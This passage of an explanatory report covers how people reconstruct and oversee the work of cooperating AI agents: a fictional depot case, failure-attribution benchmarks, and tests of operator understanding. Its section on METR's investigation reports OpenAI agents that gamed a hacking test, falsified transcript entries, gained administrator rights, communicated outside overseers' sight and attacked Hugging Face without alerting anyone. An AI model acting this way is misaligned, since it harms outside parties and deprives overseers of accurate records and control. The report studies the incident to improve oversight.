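| Information relied on | Schedule entry 118, version 2, by dispatch agent 1: "Carrier may close at 15:00 today. Not confirmed." | Schedule's version history |
| Authority | Manager's rule 6: a van may leave 90% full if the supervisor approves. Approved at 14:06:40 | Approval software |
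| Response | Accepted at 14:05:30 | Dispatch agent 3 |
| Result | Van 3 left at 14:09 with 36 parcels | Gate sensor and parcel scanner |
| Left undone | Four parcels for van 3 still at bay A | Parcel scanner |

The investigator can find the mistake by comparing two rows. The schedule listed the carrier's 15:00 closing as possible, but dispatch agent 2's request listed it as certain. The schedule software supplied the original entry, so the agent couldn't hide the difference by misdescribing its source.

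A record like this covers only handoffs that go through the message system. If agents can leave notes for each other elsewhere, the depot also has to log who reads from and writes to every shared location.

### Why complete logs can leave a joint decision unexplained

Suppose the depot had kept a complete log for each agent but no handoff records. Dispatch agent 1's log would show that it found an old holiday notice and wrote a note marked as unconfirmed. Dispatch agent 2's log would show that it planned around a 15:00 closing time. Dispatch agent 3's log would show that it received a request with a reason, checked the load, got approval and opened the gate. Someone who read the logs one at a time could find all three agents' actions sensible.

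Nobody asked the carrier when it closed. Dispatch agent 1 left the question to whoever used the note, dispatch agent 2 treated the schedule as reliable, and dispatch agent 3 relied on the request. Nobody had assigned the call to any of them, so no log contains an entry for it. This happened partly because the depot had not decided who should confirm a note before others act on it.

Separate logs can also make the order of events unclear. Dispatch agent 1 might correct its note at 14:04 by its own clock, and dispatch agent 2 might read the schedule at 14:05 by another. If the clocks could be two minutes apart, an operator can't tell from the logs whether dispatch agent 2 ignored the correction or never saw it. A version number on the note would show which version dispatch agent 2 read.

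Even perfectly linked logs record only what happened, not whether the van would have left early anyway, perhaps because another van needed the bay. If the carrier's agent had supplied the closing time, part of the explanation would be in the carrier's records.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a mistaken action in a failed run as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would make the run succeed, with everything before it unchanged and the later steps allowed to adjust. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

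This rule produces an awkward result for van 3. The van would have waited if dispatch agent 1 had confirmed the closing time, if dispatch agent 2 had kept the words "not confirmed", or if dispatch agent 3 had asked about them. The earliest of these steps belongs to dispatch agent 1, the only agent that marked the information as doubtful. Whether its note was a mistake depends on what one expects of a note. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid attributions, and proposes listing each candidate step with the reason for blaming it. This list is more useful than a single culprit to an investigator who wants to prevent the next failure.

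To find out whether language models can do this work, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, which were trying to answer questions that required browsing the web or reading files. An algorithm assembled all but one of the systems, and their logs have at most 10 steps. People designed the remaining one, Magentic-One, whose logs have up to 130 steps. Three experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. They spent 84 hours, a little under half an hour per run, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers.

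The researchers tested three ways of using a model, mainly GPT-4o, to find a mistake in a log. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake.

| Average on Who&When, 2025 | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best result | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Random guessing | about 21% | about 12% |

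Reading the whole log worked best for finding the agent responsible for a failure. Going step by step worked best for finding the step where the mistake happened, though it barely beat guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods almost never found the exact step. But reading the whole log got within five steps of the mistake in 43 per cent of the Magentic-One runs, which could save a person some reading. The methods were also better at finding overall patterns than at explaining individual cases, since all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. A manager could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but not to explain what happened to van 3.

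Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark. On short logs, the best scores were 67 per cent for identifying the agent responsible for the failure (Claude Opus 5) and 52 per cent for identifying the step (GPT-5.6 Terra). On long logs, they were 82 per cent for the agent (Claude Opus 5) and 39 per cent for the step (Claude Opus 4.8).

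These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2025. The percentages fit a test on 63 short and 28 long logs rather than all 184, so 39 per cent would be 11 of the 28 long logs. Finding the right agent in the long logs is also easier than it sounds, because Magentic-One's web-browsing agent made more of the decisive errors than any other agent. Still, the best model probably missed the step in more than half of the long logs.

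Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to pick out the mistaken step from the internal activity of seven small models. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the step in 48 per cent of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14 per cent. The model's activity therefore contained information that didn't reach its answers. But the classifier, unlike the model, had learned from labelled examples, so some of the gap may come from patterns it learned in the benchmark, such as where mistakes tend to occur.

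*ASCon* (2026) reports that a model built for failure attribution scored higher on identifying the step (64 per cent) and about the same on identifying the agent (82 per cent). Its main test used a different set of failures, from mathematics, code and agent tasks, so it doesn't show that ASCon would beat the newest general models on Who&When.

Part of the difficulty is that experts' labels are uncertain. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs that avoids this problem because its developers know what caused each failure. They took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. The drawback is that a run with one inserted error is simpler than the case of van 3, to which three agents contributed.

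Sometimes no agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. A program that always names an agent as the cause would have been wrong in all 12.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to understand about 1,200 agents that had worked together for days without permission. Benchmark failures, by contrast, involve a few agents and a known wrong answer.

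In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve data as proof. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some with impossible tasks found that they could leave messages through a shared internal service. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

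Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. They couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

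METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. It also admits that it made some judgement calls with the aim of not discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators gained |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later 285 | A first account, with serious doubts about what was missing |
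| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Approximate times, the contents of many shared files, and evidence that most of the activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The main projects, the role of a leading coordinator, and the discovery of falsified entries |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. During the second visit, the investigators took random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. For 15 messages about the attack, they found only three of the writers. OpenAI's larger check later suggested that the 285 transcripts held about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

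For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by whether the agent had used the message board, a simpler rule than before. This brought in agents that had worked on the board before the attack, which changed the account of what had happened. The attack had grown out of a much larger effort to cheat on the test. The agents had already worked out how to produce the required proof without doing their tasks. But in their reasoning they wrongly assumed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject proof obtained this way, so they looked for information about how the scorer worked, including at Hugging Face.

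Many of the assignments on the board came from one agent, which called itself "PHASEONE" followed by a second part that OpenAI redacted. It directed hundreds of other agents and had taken over its work from an agent with a similar name and the same task. Until the last visit, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some project. Identities assigned by the login system, like those in the sample handoff record, would have prevented this confusion.

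### Analysis agents and their errors

The investigators couldn't read the transcripts themselves because many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two million tokens are about 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 130,000 hours.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed agents of their own. In each of 12 sweeps, the model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or trying to alert them. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages.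 This gave the investigators the same problem with their own agents as with OpenAI's, because they didn't have time to read and use much of what some sweeps produced.

The analysis agents made several kinds of error:

- One left out a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
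- An early sweep for deception missed the falsified entries altogether, and a later sweep designed to find them still missed a known case.
- One described an agent that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, without making clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

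The last error was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This worries METR because it would consistently make the agents look better than they were. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no case of the model lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. A second model from another company might have revealed some of the bias towards the agents, although it could have had biases of its own.

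People read many of the board's messages and selected parts of many transcripts, mostly parts that analysis agents had flagged. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote on X that they tried to check the most important claims by hand and had the agents present their evidence so that a person could follow it. For some anecdotes in the report, nobody read enough of the transcript to confirm what had happened.

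The best-checked results are those the investigators could compare with evidence other than the analysis agents' accounts. On the last visit, they repeated the tracing test with 100 random messages. An analysis agent traced 93 messages to the exact actions that wrote them and found a likely writer for six more, but could not explain the remaining one. This is good evidence that the transcripts covered nearly all the agents that had used the board. But many transcripts had gaps or ended early, so METR estimates that they captured a little over 90 per cent of the activity.

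The transcripts also had no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had received the current time, for instance in a reply from a website, and spaced the other actions evenly between those moments. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. The test drew more heavily on stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

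Such errors can affect which agent gets the credit or blame. At least three agents seem to have falsified an entry before the agent whose demonstration made the practice spread. METR doesn't know why other agents didn't adopt the earlier methods, and notes that its timestamps may be wrong.

### Records the agents could alter

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries, in which the recorded command did not produce the recorded result. The ones METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. METR expects the true number to be somewhat higher and can't rule out subtler cases. In their reasoning, the agents consistently described the purpose as fooling the scorer, not people, but a false entry also misleads any person who reads it.

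Some agents also edited logs in their own workspaces. These edits did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. The transcripts did include falsified results, because the agents had tampered with the results before they were recorded. Protecting a log from later changes is therefore not enough, since an entry may already be false when it is recorded. At least one record of each important action must come from a source that the agent cannot write to. At the depot, the gate sensor supplies such a record for van 3, as long as the dispatch agents have no access to the sensor or its software.

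By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran the message board, so they may have been able to change its contents before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR saw no successful deletion and thinks significant changes are unlikely, but it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

Greenblatt concluded that there are not yet good methods for understanding or overseeing what groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve. He half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI analysis. The analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they studied, but the incident was still not easy to understand. Each could read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts, and their explanations were often overconfident. He thinks agents' ability to carry out large,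 unwanted projects is growing faster than better models' ability to help investigators.

He adds that conditions in this case were fairly favourable. The agents reasoned and communicated in ordinary language, they were not generally much more capable than people, and the investigators had no strong reason to expect sabotage from their own tools. Future incidents may lack all these advantages.

The investigation still showed how the board began, which projects grew out of it and how the attack developed. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack took off, over 90 per cent joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a person found between three and six, none of which did.

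The evidence is strongest for the overall sequence of events and for common patterns, where a few misread transcripts make little difference. But some totals depend heavily on definitions. At least 20 per cent of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts by a narrow test, and around 50 per cent by a looser one.

Claims about individual agents are less certain. The main evidence for their motives is their written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual reasons. The investigators couldn't work out why some agents connected Hugging Face with the software they had to break into, or why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

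Much of their effort went into finding out who had written a message, who had read it, and when. A handoff record contains this information, but an official message system wouldn't have recorded messages on a board that OpenAI didn't know about. Logging every agent's reads and writes in the shared service, under an identity the agent couldn't choose, would have saved much of the work.

### Reconstructing an incident, step by step

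An investigator can apply the lessons of the benchmarks and the OpenAI case in the following order. The early steps protect and complete the evidence, because even a sensible analysis can't be repaired later if it used the wrong records.

1. **Copy the records.** Do this before anyone restarts, corrects or deletes an agent, and store the copy where no agent can reach it. Include the versions of instructions, shared files and schedules that were in force at the time.

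2. **Confirm the outcome from an independent source.** For van 3, this means the gate sensor and the parcel scanner. Check as well whether something other than an agent explains the loss, such as a broken scanner.

3. **Collect records by contact.** Start with every agent that used the same van, file or message channel, whether or not it looks suspicious. Then take random messages and try to find their writers. If many writers are missing, get more records before drawing conclusions.

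4. **Build one timeline.** Use the clocks of systems outside the agents where possible, and give a margin of error for each estimated time. If two events are closer together than the margin, leave their order open.

5. **Work backwards from the harm.** For each action, find what the agent had read and who wrote it, and compare the wording on both sides of every handoff. An interaction graph can help to find the path. For van 3, the path leads from the gate to the request, and from the request to the unconfirmed note.

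6. **List several possible causes.** Software can help by pointing out steps that differ from normal runs, as a method in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does before a language model examines them. Include missing actions and missing rules, which such software may overlook. Keep the step where things first went off course separate from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two because they need not be the same.

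7. **Test the causes by replaying the run.** Use a simulation, change one thing at a time, and repeat each version, because a model's behaviour varies. If the van leaves early in 9 of 10 replays with the original request and in 1 of 10 when the request includes "not confirmed", the dropped words probably mattered. If the old model is no longer available, as in the OpenAI case, record that this test was impossible.

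8. **Use analysis agents to find evidence, and have people judge it.** Ask for the exact entry behind every claim. A person should open the entries on which the conclusion depends, and also some that the analysis agent passed over. Before trusting a search that finds nothing, plant a few known examples and see whether it finds them.

9. **Write down how certain each finding is.** For van 3, the records can establish that the words "not confirmed" disappeared between the schedule and the request. That their loss caused the early departure is an inference from the replays. Why dispatch agent 2 dropped them may remain unknown, but the depot can still require a confirmed closing time before any van leaves early.

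If the handoff records are good, an investigator could probably do this for one van within the depot's limit of one working day, since the experts who labelled Who&When needed about half an hour per run. Without such records, the investigator would first have to work out which agents had communicated.

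## Testing whether operators understand

The depot requires the supervisor to stop 95 per cent of the dispatch agents' wrong actions. Good displays and records make that possible, but somebody still has to check that she does it. Her own account of how well she follows what the agents are doing would be very weak evidence, though it is the easiest to get.

Researchers often measure situation awareness with questionnaires because they are easy to administer, but people can't report what they failed to notice. A supervisor who never saw robot 14 blocking the aisle would sincerely rate her awareness as high. Ratings given at the end of a session also depend on how well the session went and how much of it the supervisor remembers.

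Users' opinions of the display are no better as evidence of understanding. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising fleets of drones, had users rate how useful and easy they found the system, but used a separate test to measure what they knew.

Richard and colleagues reviewed how military agents are tested, but deliberately did not assess whether people can supervise these agents. That would require evidence from experiments on people, and the testing practices they reviewed included none. The best methods for testing whether operators understand an agent come instead from human factors research.

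### Pausing the work

The standard test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While the operator works in a simulation, the tester freezes it at moments she can't predict, hides her screens and asks her what is going on. The tester later compares her answers with the simulation's log.

At the depot, the tester might ask which robots are late, which vans the delay affects and which bay will have the longest backlog in ten minutes. These questions cover Endsley's three levels. The tester should also ask about authority and omissions, such as which bookings nobody has confirmed.

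*FleetScape* scores questions about the present by comparing two lists:

score = items in both her answer and the truth / items in either

Suppose robots 3, 7 and 14 are late and an operator names 7, 14 and 18. Two robots are on both lists and four are on at least one, so she scores 2/4 = 0.5. Naming all 20 robots would score only 3/20 = 0.15, so she can't do well by guessing widely.

A depot can't freeze a real floor while vans are arriving and people are walking about. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) explains that this is why researchers are looking for measures they can take during the work. SAGAT also partly tests memory. A supervisor who can't recall robot 7's battery level may still know exactly where to read it. And once she has heard the questions, she may watch the items they cover more closely.

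A good score also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since measured situation awareness is only moderately linked to performance across studies. There is no agreed pass mark either. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, was written to give practical guidance because the existing reviews were scattered across tools and fields.

### Asking what the agent will do next

To test prediction, the tester pauses the simulation, asks the operator what one agent will do next, then resumes the simulation and checks the answer. *FleetScape* gave a point for a prediction if it was consistent with the person's stated reason. This filters out some lucky guesses, but a prediction can follow from its reason and still be wrong, so the depot should also compare it with what happened.

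A high score may mean little if agents rarely change what they are doing. If a robot is still on the same task a minute later in 80 per cent of cases, someone who always answers "the same" will score 80 per cent without looking at the screen. The tester should therefore measure how much of the remaining room she uses:

skill = (her score − baseline) / (100 − baseline)

An operator who scores 90 per cent against a baseline of 80 per cent has a skill of (90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.5. Choosing more test moments just before an agent changes course also helps.

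A language-model agent can act differently in the same situation, so a low score may not be the operator's fault. If dispatch agent 2 releases the van in seven of ten replays of the same moment and holds it in three, even someone who understood the agent perfectly would predict its choice correctly only 70 per cent of the time. If that is too low, the depot has to change the agent.

An operator who knows an agent's routine but not the reason for it can still pass a prediction test. If dispatch agent 2 releases van 3 at four o'clock every day, the supervisor can predict this without knowing that on Monday the agent lost its authority to release the van.

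### Seeding errors

A seeded error is a fault that a tester deliberately places among an operator's cases to see whether she catches it. Seeding errors comes closest to testing what the depot cares about. Someone writes wrong requests modelled on the dispatch agents' past mistakes and mixes them in with the real ones. Software discards them whatever the supervisor decides, so approving one does no harm. She should know that the depot runs these tests, but not when.

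Suppose she catches 18 of 24. Her score is 75 per cent, but another 24 cases would probably have given a different score. Wilson's method gives a range of plausible values for her true catch rate. Here p is the share she caught, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval:

middle = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.716

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.165

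The interval therefore runs from about 55 to 88 per cent. The manager can claim that she probably catches more than half of errors like these under similar conditions. He can conclude that she falls short of the required 95 per cent, which is well above the interval. But he can't claim that she is better than a colleague who caught 15 of 24, because that colleague's interval runs from about 43 to 79 per cent and overlaps heavily with hers.

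Tighter claims need many more cases:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| Her catch rate is within 10 points of a measured 75% | About 72 |
| Her catch rate is within 5 points of a measured 75% | About 290 |
| She catches more than 95%, with no misses in the test | 59 |
| She catches more than 95%, with at most one miss | 93 |
| She catches more than 95%, with at most two misses | 124 |

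The 59-case test is shorter, but good operators will often fail it. An operator who catches 99 per cent of errors on average has only a 55 per cent chance of completing it without a miss, compared with an 87 per cent chance of passing the 124-case test.

These figures assume that the cases are independent. Twenty-four versions of the same wrong address show little more than whether she checks addresses. The test also covers only mistakes that somebody thought of. The tester has to count the good requests she blocks separately. Seeded errors should be rare, because she will read more carefully than on a normal day if every third request is wrong.

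### Reconstructing a finished job

In a reconstruction test, a reviewer receives the records of a finished job and writes down what each agent did, on whose authority, for what recorded reason, and what it left undone. This suits the depot's investigator, but operators need the skill too. In the opening study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review its work. One participant found it hard to go back to the work after not checking it immediately.

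The tester prepares a list of facts beforehand. For van 3, the list might have ten, including who approved the release, the carrier's closing time as listed in the schedule, and how many parcels stayed behind. The tester measures the share of facts the reviewer gets right, the number of false statements in the account, and the time taken. False statements must be counted separately because a fluent account can include all ten facts and three false ones. If two reviewers working separately produce different accounts, the records are probably ambiguous.

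The correct answers must come from sources the agents can't write to. The test should also include some jobs that went well, since people search harder for a problem when they know there was one. Even then, the test shows only that someone can understand the job when given plenty of time. The supervisor may still have missed everything while the job was running.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

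All these tests can also measure calibration, which is how well a person's confidence matches how often she is right. After each judgement, the supervisor states how sure she is, from 0 to 100 per cent. If she is right about 80 per cent of the time when she says 80 per cent, she is well calibrated at that level.

The tester should also average her confidence separately for right and wrong judgements. The figures below are invented and compare two displays.

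| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 75% | 75% |
| Average confidence when right | 80% | 90% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 50% | 85% |
| Average confidence overall | 72.5% | 88.75% |

With the old display, the operator's overall confidence is close to her accuracy. If she passed every case where she was less than 60 per cent sure to a colleague, those cases would include many of her mistakes. With the new display, she is wrong just as often, but she is nearly as sure of her mistakes as of her correct judgements, so she would pass on very few of the mistakes.

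A manager who asked only about confidence would see a rise of 16 points and probably buy the new display. But operators who become more confident without becoming more accurate will check less and make just as many mistakes, as may have happened with the new interface in the last Microsoft study.

Richard and colleagues point out that operators can't adjust their reliance on a system properly unless somebody has established how well it performs. The depot should measure how often the dispatch agents are wrong before it judges whether the supervisor trusts them too much.

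### How understanding wears off

An operator who passes every test in her first week may fail them six months later. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence. When agents ask for permission, this bias can lead operators to approve requests without checking them.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). An earlier, undated Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives 93 per cent. Neither figure shows how many prompts people read, because a careful user would also approve 97 per cent if that share of the requests were fine. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that they may review requests less carefully, though they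 may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

Anthropic also reports a seeded-error test, which is much better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent (confidence interval about 12 to 16 per cent). They caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

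Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers blocked six that it allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total only to 943.

The company published these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier. There is reason to expect better from the depot's supervisor, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The article doesn't state how many safe commands they refused. Each tester saw only one seeded error, so the result describes the group but can't show which individuals were careful. The classifier can't fully replace human review, since it missed 17 per cent of the 52 real cases in the earlier article where Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

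Another cause is the out-of-the-loop effect, in which people who have been watching a machine do a task struggle to take over when it fails. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions in a specialised field. After the system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this was associated with low situation awareness. How much control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the switch from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

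A depot can test for this by switching off the dispatch agents during a rehearsal, without warning, and timing how long the supervisor takes to make her first sound decision. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) used several such failures with 30 people working at various levels of automation. The rehearsal should include a busy hour. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) found that situation awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose in an inspection task with unmanned vehicles.

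The loss of skill that Bainbridge described takes longer to show. A monthly test would reveal it before an emergency does. The supervisor would do the same kind of manual task each time, such as planning a van's load, and her time and mistakes would be compared with her first results.

### What 17 developers check and skip

Interviews can show how people change their habits to cope with agents, but they can't measure how many errors get through. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who use software agents at work.

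The developers put in much of their effort before the agent started. Some wrote files of instructions or lists of things the agent must never delete, though others kept the default settings. Many worked out a plan with the agent and divided the task into small pieces that they could test separately. After the agent had run, they went through the changed files and ran tests. One approved every line of serious production code, because colleagues would need to know how it worked. Several were happy to let the agent work on prototypes with little scrutiny.

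They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked for its reasoning. "I don't read through every single thing it does," one explained. Instead they noticed rough signs of trouble, such as a run taking unusually long. If they did find a problem partway through, some preferred to start again because correcting the agent often failed.

The agent's code was harder for the developers to review than their own would have been. One developer spent a long time just trying to change a font size, because she hadn't written the code. The developers also had to review everything again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else at the same time.

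Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four rules of thumb that developers used to save time when reviewing, and consider them necessary because the developers had more material than they could fully review. That seems fair, but each rule fails in a predictable way. A manager can plant errors in the material to find out how often each rule fails.

| Rule of thumb | When it fails | A seeded error to test it |
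|---|---|---|
| If the plan is good, the work is good | The agent departs from its plan | A sound plan, with one step that the agent carried out differently |
| If the tests pass, the code is correct | The tests don't cover the fault | A defect that every supplied test misses |
| A quick look will reveal any problem | The mistake is small and everything around it looks normal | One wrong number in a long, tidy change |
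| On unfamiliar ground, trust the agent | The reviewer can't tell good work from bad | A fault in a programming language the reviewer has just started using |

The last rule may be the hardest to give up. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He reviewed every line and thought the code looked fine, but admitted he wasn't qualified to judge it. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

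The sample limits how far these findings apply. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week or more. Most worked for well-funded companies where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. On production software, they usually delegated jobs that took an agent a minute or less, which may be why they saw little need to watch. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they provide little evidence about supervising agents that run for hours. The findings also rest on the developers' descriptions of their own habits, which nobody checked against what they did.

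### An acceptance test for the depot supervisor

This test and the depot are invented. The pass marks in the first three rows come from the sample requirement, and the rest are guesses that the manager should revise with experience.

Before the test starts, he rechecks a random sample of the dispatch agents' requests to learn how often they are wrong. He then writes 124 wrong requests that propose the wrong action, give a false reason, exceed the agent's authority or leave part of the job undone. He mixes them into ordinary shifts so that they make up one in 20 requests, and they count towards the limit of 12 requests an hour. At 96 requests in an eight-hour shift, getting through all 124 takes 26 shifts. The jams, pauses and failures take place in a simulator that replays the depot's busiest hours.

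| What the manager tests | Pass mark | What to change after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded wrong requests, each with a 90-second limit | At most 2 missed out of 124 | If the misses share a cause, show the missing fact on screen or have software check it. If they come late in the shift or at busy times, cut the number of requests |
| Right requests, which someone else has rechecked | At most 12 stopped out of 200 | Show the evidence for each request beside it, and make sure she isn't refusing whatever she has no time to read |
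| Simulated jams, each with a 5-minute limit | At most 1 wrong answer out of 46 | If she names the wrong agents, improve the group view. If she misjudges what will happen, add a forecast |
| Twenty pauses with questions about the floor | Average score of at least 0.8 | Move whatever she overlooks to the main screen, or remove items that distract her from it |
| Confidence, which she states with every decision | On average, at most 5 points above the share she gets right | Show her the mistakes she was sure about, and remove ticks or summaries that reassure without evidence |
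| Sudden failure of the dispatch agents for 30 minutes | At most 20% slower than when she first trained, with no more mistakes | Have her plan some vans by hand every week |

A late answer counts as a miss. Stopping a request for a reason unrelated to the fault also counts as a miss, because the operator would probably approve a similar request next time. The software therefore prompts her for a one-line explanation whenever she stops a request.

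If three supervisors all miss the same wrong address, the problem is more likely to be the display than a lack of training. If only one of them misses it, more training makes more sense. After any change, the manager needs to seed new errors, because the supervisors will recognise the old ones.

The full test takes over five weeks, so the depot can't repeat it whenever someone adjusts a dispatch agent's instructions. For small changes, the manager could use 24 seeded errors to detect a drop in the supervisor's catch rate. A supervisor who still catches 95 per cent of errors has only a 3 per cent chance of missing four or more of the 24. If she misses that many, the manager withdraws the change or starts the full test again, and he is responsible for the mistakes until she passes.
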